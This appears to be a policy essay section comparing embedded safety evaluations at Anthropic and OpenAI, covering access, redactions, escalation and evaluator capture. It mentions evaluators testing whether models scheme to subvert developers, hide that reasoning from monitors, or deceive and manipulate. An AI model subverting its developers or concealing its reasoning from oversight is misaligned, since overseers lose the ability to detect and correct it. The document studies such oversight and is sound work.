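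### The placements compared

The table compares METR's long assessment at Anthropic with the four placements that OpenAI announced in November. A dash marks a detail that remains unclear.

| Evaluator and company | People and duration | Access | Payment | Redaction | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Internal data on models, computing, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews; a private risk report | None; Anthropic supplied free tokens | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | – |
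| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | – | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |
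| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large training run | METR accepts no funding from AI companies | OpenAI removes confidential information before publication | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Analysis of models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | – | OpenAI removes confidential information before publication | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes |

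OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, but the evaluators' work varies widely.

**Apollo.** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest OpenAI placement with a published team size. At 24 person-months, it is as large as the four-month engagement in the earlier cost comparison. Apollo will test four claims, which it had already set out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

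1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, because clean tests and logs are much less reassuring if a model can plan subversion without leaving visible signs. Examining the first claim also helps, since evaluators who find that training rewarded subversion know to look harder for it. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the other three claims.

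Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless it confirms the information independently or gets an attestation from OpenAI. For example, it can't report an engineer's claim that the team skipped a planned test if it finds no record of this and OpenAI won't attest to it. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from unconfirmed claims, but readers may learn only that some information is missing.

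In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. This reporting is useful because it makes any refusal of an important request public.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. A main reason for embedding evaluators is to study models before release, yet the public report will cover only released ones. Transluce will send a complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a worrying result, but outsiders would have no way to tell whether it should have.

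OpenAI wants METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run rather than only checking claims that OpenAI has chosen. But the first phase covers only one run, so misbehaviour in others could go unnoticed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

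Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz writes that this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work could be valuable and still give the public little independent assurance, because Goodfire is mainly helping the company rather than checking it.

The OpenAI placements are best understood as separate investigations, each with unusually deep access to one part of the company. None yet provides the continuous evaluation that GovAI recommends.

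### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most substantial result so far from evaluators working inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. A company whose models help build better models could advance too fast for its own safety work or outside oversight to keep up.

METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employees' use of AI. It also read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

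The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
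|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The figure is lower with other developers' models, and there are at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

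METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and goals, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Many of the benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

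In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey. By November, access to internal data allowed METR to produce its own estimate.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative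 than "less than two".

The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close and uncertain the judgement was. Outside testers with access only to a model could not have discovered this.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

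METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This concern is reasonable. If METR had described exactly which uses of AI saved Anthropic the most time, rivals could have copied them and sped up too. But the same concern could justify removing almost any useful evidence, as could the open letter's exception for intellectual property and Amodei's September promise, which would allow Anthropic to redact anything commercially sensitive.

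METR handled the redactions well. It had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

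Readers can examine the benchmark estimates themselves but must rely on METR's judgement for much of the rest. A confidential review by a second evaluator, as suggested earlier for dangerous evidence, would reduce that dependence.

The assessment attracted attention despite the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Some people also called for new regulation. These reactions show that embedded evaluators can influence public debate, but not that Anthropic changed its plans.

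### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics say that OpenAI's placements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow areas to examine, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

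Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators discover what they have overlooked. Their help is especially important when a problem falls between two teams' responsibilities, because the approved contacts may not know about it.

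The rule could also discourage people from raising concerns. An employee who wants to tell Apollo about a problem must either be on the approved list or let the company know about the conversation. The October dismissals may discourage employees further. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, which OpenAI considers the most important for checking its main safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees and request a formal statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally.

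OpenAI is right that the access is unusual. Few outsiders have been able to examine a frontier developer's unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems. Starting with a limited trial also makes sense, since a mistake could expose valuable secrets. But Transluce has deep access to selected parts of the company, which it says is not comparable to "employee-like" access, even though it has every reason to describe its placement favourably.

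The lack of agreed standards is a weaker defence. Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had called for access equivalent to that of "highly privileged employees". GovAI had also published detailed recommendations. OpenAI didn't have to accept either proposal, but it could have explained which parts it was rejecting and why.

On present evidence, OpenAI has started a worthwhile programme but hasn't kept Altman's promise, though it still could. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI could also let assessors talk to any relevant employee, then check the assessors' notes for trade secrets before they leave the building. That would protect most of the sensitive information without letting the company control who speaks to the assessors.

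### When evaluators get too close

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may begin to see its problems as its staff do. This is a form of capture, in which people who are supposed to scrutinise an organisation gradually come to favour it. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. Evaluators find it harder to write a report that embarrasses the engineers after eating lunch with them, seeing how hard they work and learning why each compromise seemed reasonable.

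Suppose a monitoring system produces 40 alerts a week, and a helpful engineer explains to an evaluator why each one is harmless. By the third month, the evaluator may stop asking. If the engineer was right every time, the evaluator has learned something useful about false alarms. But a newcomer might notice that several of the explanations depend on the same untested assumption.

Capture is hard to detect because an evaluator who becomes less worried during a placement may have lost some independence, or may have discovered a safeguard that outsiders didn't know about. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who aren't embedded should periodically review the findings. For example, they could read a random sample of alerts before hearing an engineer's explanations, then compare their judgements with the embedded evaluator's.

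Evaluators can also have practical reasons to stay on good terms with a company. Transluce may be writing its first report on OpenAI while it negotiates access for the next one. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on methods of preventing scheming, so it may have to judge training techniques that it helped to test. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even after refusing one offer, an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company has a reason to avoid a damaging dispute with it.

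METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence that evaluators can work inside a company without becoming lenient. After 11 weeks there, METR reported that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and criticised how the company had described its progress. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of evidence the public can't see, so outsiders can't fully judge whether METR was too lenient.

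Other professions restrict the jobs that inspectors can take next. For one year after leaving, for example, certain senior American bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's procedures also include waiting periods for its assessors. Such rules weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but they make recruitment harder.

The partial rotation suggested earlier would help here too, because newcomers could question old assumptions. Before a placement, evaluators could also list the results that would worry them and give the list to a colleague outside the company. If they later decided that one of those results was acceptable, they would have to explain what changed their minds.
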